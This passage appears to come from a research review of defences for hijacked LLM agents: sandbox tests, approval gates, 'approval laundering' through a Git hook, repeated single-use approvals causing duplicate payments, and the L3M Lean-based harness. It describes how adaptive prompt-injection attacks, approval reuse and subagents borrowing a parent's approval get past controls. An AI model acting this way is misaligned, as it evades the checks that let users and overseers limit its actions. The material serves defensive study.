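These scores might understate how well the models would do under supervision. A model that stopped to ask a person for confirmation scored the same as one that went ahead, because the scoring assumed that a hijacked agent would approve its own request. The same rule applied to the gate, but the gate could refuse an action outright. The comparison is relevant to an unattended agent that can approve its own requests, but much less so to one with a careful user.

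The models were also inconsistent, even with randomness set to its minimum. All five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A fixed rule may also be wrong, but it gives the same answer each time.

### How reliable the 7.7% figure is

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox, so the researcher also ran 94 dangerous commands against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the five of the 94 commands that the simulation predicted would succeed were different from the five that did.

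Of the five real successes, three deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. In the fourth, the test agent's own scratch files had confused the result. The fifth deleted a file outside the workspace, on a different drive. The simulation was built on the false assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deletion there.

The real tests still suggest that the sandbox is important. Turning it off allowed 45 of 88 commands to run that it had refused, and no command changed in the opposite direction. The overall reduction in attacks is therefore believable, but the 7.7% figure is a poor guide to which attacks would succeed.

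The paper has a single author, who both designed the defence and judged it. He or she also repaired faults that the benchmark exposed, and the main results come from the fourth version of the system and the seventh revision of its policy. Some of the success may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark's cases. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and nobody else has tried the system on a different set of attacks.

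The experiment also used fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier results for twelve defences that work on the model's input. Almost no attacks reportedly succeeded against them in fixed tests, but success rates rose above 90% when attackers could respond to the defence. The paper has no evidence that defences which check actions would fail as badly. Persuasive text can't make a hash check accept a changed file, but an attacker could look for harmful actions that the gate's rules allow.

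The paper reports four faults that its benchmark found and design review had missed. One let the agent reuse a single-use approval, although the log entry looked normal. Another was a programming error that made the system refuse two kinds of request every time, so it appeared safer than it was. The log also lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. A file lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

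### What an exact approval doesn't cover

An unchanged command can still do more than the user expects. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact Git command in a project with a Git hook. In 9 of 20 runs, the hook added changes that the user had not meant to commit. Wang built the project to cause this problem, so the rate doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

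Wang then replayed the runs with stricter approvals that also named the agent and the session. These blocked all 18 cases in which a subagent had used the main agent's approval, but only one of the nine Git cases. In the other eight, the command was the one the user had approved, and the extra effect came from a file that the approval didn't mention.

Even single-use approvals can let an action happen twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that tracks only used approvals may issue a new one, and the agent then sends the money a second time. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time.

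The fix is to keep a lasting record of the user's decision, including how many times the action may happen, so that a repeated request is matched to the same record. The bank also has to recognise a repeated transfer by a fixed identifier, because a record on the agent's side can't show whether a payment went through if the bank never replied.

### L3M and its proofs

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon harness that separates these roles more widely. The harness is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For builds, no party both writes a program and runs it.

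An agent may edit a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so a change to any of them cancels the approval. This hash covers more than a hash of one script would, though it might still miss a script that another program starts automatically, as in Wang's test.

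For larger builds, one agent can compile the code but not run the result, while another can run the result but not change it. L3M supports this division but doesn't require it. Compiling can execute code, so the compiling agent still needs a sandbox.

L3M makes a deliberate exception for small tools. An agent can write a Lean program and use it if the program passes checks before it loads. As with TACIT, the program must declare what it needs to access. It receives only permissions the agent already has, so writing a tool gives the agent no extra authority.

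The proofs cover specific checks in the harness, and each has limits.

| What Eisenach and colleagues proved | What it depends on or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A new agent gets no more authority than its parent | A person can grant it more later |
| A file path can't lead outside the agent's folders | The proof covers the written path, and other software has to check links |
| L3M can restore a file after a recorded edit | Git must return the bytes it stored |
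| By default, a tool goes to review if its effects can't be undone and its permissions don't limit its reach | The reviewing model can still make a mistake |

No proof covers a whole session. The guarantees also depend on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, some small C programs and the person who sets the permissions. Like the other systems, L3M can't stop a hijacked model from misusing the permissions it already has.

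The evaluation measured how much these limits reduce task completion and did not test attacks. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Claude Code solved 59.5% within three attempts with its permission checks off. L3M solved 41.7% with a shell and no review, and 27.0% without a shell. All three configurations used Claude Opus 5. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell to L3M's lack of tuning, but removing the shell accounts for the further drop. They describe L3M without a shell as keeping about two thirds of the work, though the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18.

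To reduce approval fatigue, L3M also has a second model review risky calls and discuss them with the agent. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that would go to a person. Review increased model calls by about 85% but made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved. In the tests, a fixed setting replaced the person, so the results don't show whether people would judge the few remaining requests well.
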